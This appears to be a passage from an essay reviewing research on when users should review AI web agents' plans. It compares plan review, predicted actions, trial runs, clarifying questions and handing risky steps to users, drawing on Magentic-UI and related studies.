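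Even an agent that plans well has good reason to ask for review when the plan depends on knowledge or preferences that only the user has. A plan to order a large pizza is flawed if the user wants a small one. The worked example leaves out this benefit because the crowdworkers' errands were not their own, so review probably helps more with a user's real tasks. But a familiar task may need no review if the agent already learned what it needed from the user last time.

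Review is also worthwhile when **a wrong start would waste hours**. Suppose a misunderstood request wastes three hours, and a two-minute review would prevent half of these failures. If harmful edits are rare, review saves more time than it takes when more than about one plan in 45 is flawed. Those three hours are the agent's time, though, and the user may have spent them on other work. Someone who needs the result by the end of the afternoon loses much more from a failed run than someone who left the agent to work overnight.

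For short tasks, it would often be better to let the agent search and then check the result, because reviewing a plan could take as long as running it. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed. Similarly, He and colleagues say that full control may be undesirable for simple tasks such as setting an alarm, where controlling the agent can take more effort than doing the task by hand.

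### Cheaper ways to involve the user

Researchers have proposed several ways to get the benefits of review with less effort, or to make the review itself more useful:

| Proposal | Errors it suits | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Show the predicted action beside each step | Steps the system cannot carry out as written | He and colleagues proposed it but did not test it |
| Do a trial run before the review | Errors that arise only in execution | He and colleagues proposed it but did not test it |
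| Ask clarifying questions instead of showing a full plan | Missing preferences and facts | Kumar and colleagues tested questions together with a plan, not in place of one |
| Assign risky steps to the user | Irreversible or sensitive actions | Feng and colleagues tested assigning steps, but not on the basis of risk |

Predicted actions would have exposed the fault in the currency plan. Beside step 2, the user would have seen a single call to buy euros and no call to sell the dollars. In the television task, she would have seen the agent submit the repair request twice. Predictions might also prevent harmful edits, since someone about to delete the step that cancels Thursday's alarm would see the cancellation disappear from the predicted actions.

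Updating the predictions after each edit would require more model calls and perhaps more waiting. The predictions would also add text to plans that were already long. They are least useful when a step depends on results that don't exist yet, such as the choice of itinerary for the trip to Japan.

A trial run would solve that problem. He and colleagues suggest letting the agent plan and carry out the whole task in a simulation. The user then looks at the outcome and decides whether to revise the plan or the actions. This way, the user could look for a mistake in a result instead of imagining it from a plan.

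People would still miss some errors, since many trusted the result of the currency task even after the task had failed. A trial run also adds as much time as a full run and needs a realistic copy of the websites or services involved. The SHRIMP study of robot arms can't show how much a simulation helps, because every version of its interface included one.

**Clarifying questions** are the most promising of the four when the agent lacks information. In the spreadsheet study, they prompted about six times as many requirements as reading the plan did. Two of the Magentic-UI participants appreciated being interrupted for questions, and five wanted more of them when a task was vague. For restaurant recommendations, one of the five wanted the agent to ask about budget and diet. Two participants preferred to get several questions at once, which would also reduce interruptions.

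Answering an agent's question takes less effort than checking a 15-line plan, and the user is less likely to break a sound plan by accident. But the agent has to detect its own uncertainty. In the currency task, the agent's plan already assumed an answer to whether one step could hold two trades, so it had no reason to ask.

**Assigning risky steps to the user** is already possible in some systems. In Cocoa, Feng and colleagues let scientists choose which steps to keep, but they mostly kept steps that needed judgement, and a poor literature search does little damage. Magentic-UI can also hand steps to the user, but its instructions tell the Orchestrator to ask for help only after the other agents have tried. An agent that is about to make the wrong payment may have had no difficulty that would trigger this rule, so the action guard has to catch the mistake. Mozannar and colleagues note that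 developers have no clear signal for when to interrupt, and they based their own rule on informal testing.

Users also disagree about which steps are sensitive. Two Magentic-UI participants wanted full control over information such as passwords, while two others wanted the system to know their passwords for convenience. Personal settings would accommodate both, but people who are more inclined to trust automation would probably keep the fewest steps for themselves. In the plan-then-execute study, these people saw less risk in the tasks (correlation −0.36) and were slightly worse at telling correct results from wrong ones. Payments and other irreversible actions should therefore need the user's approval by default.
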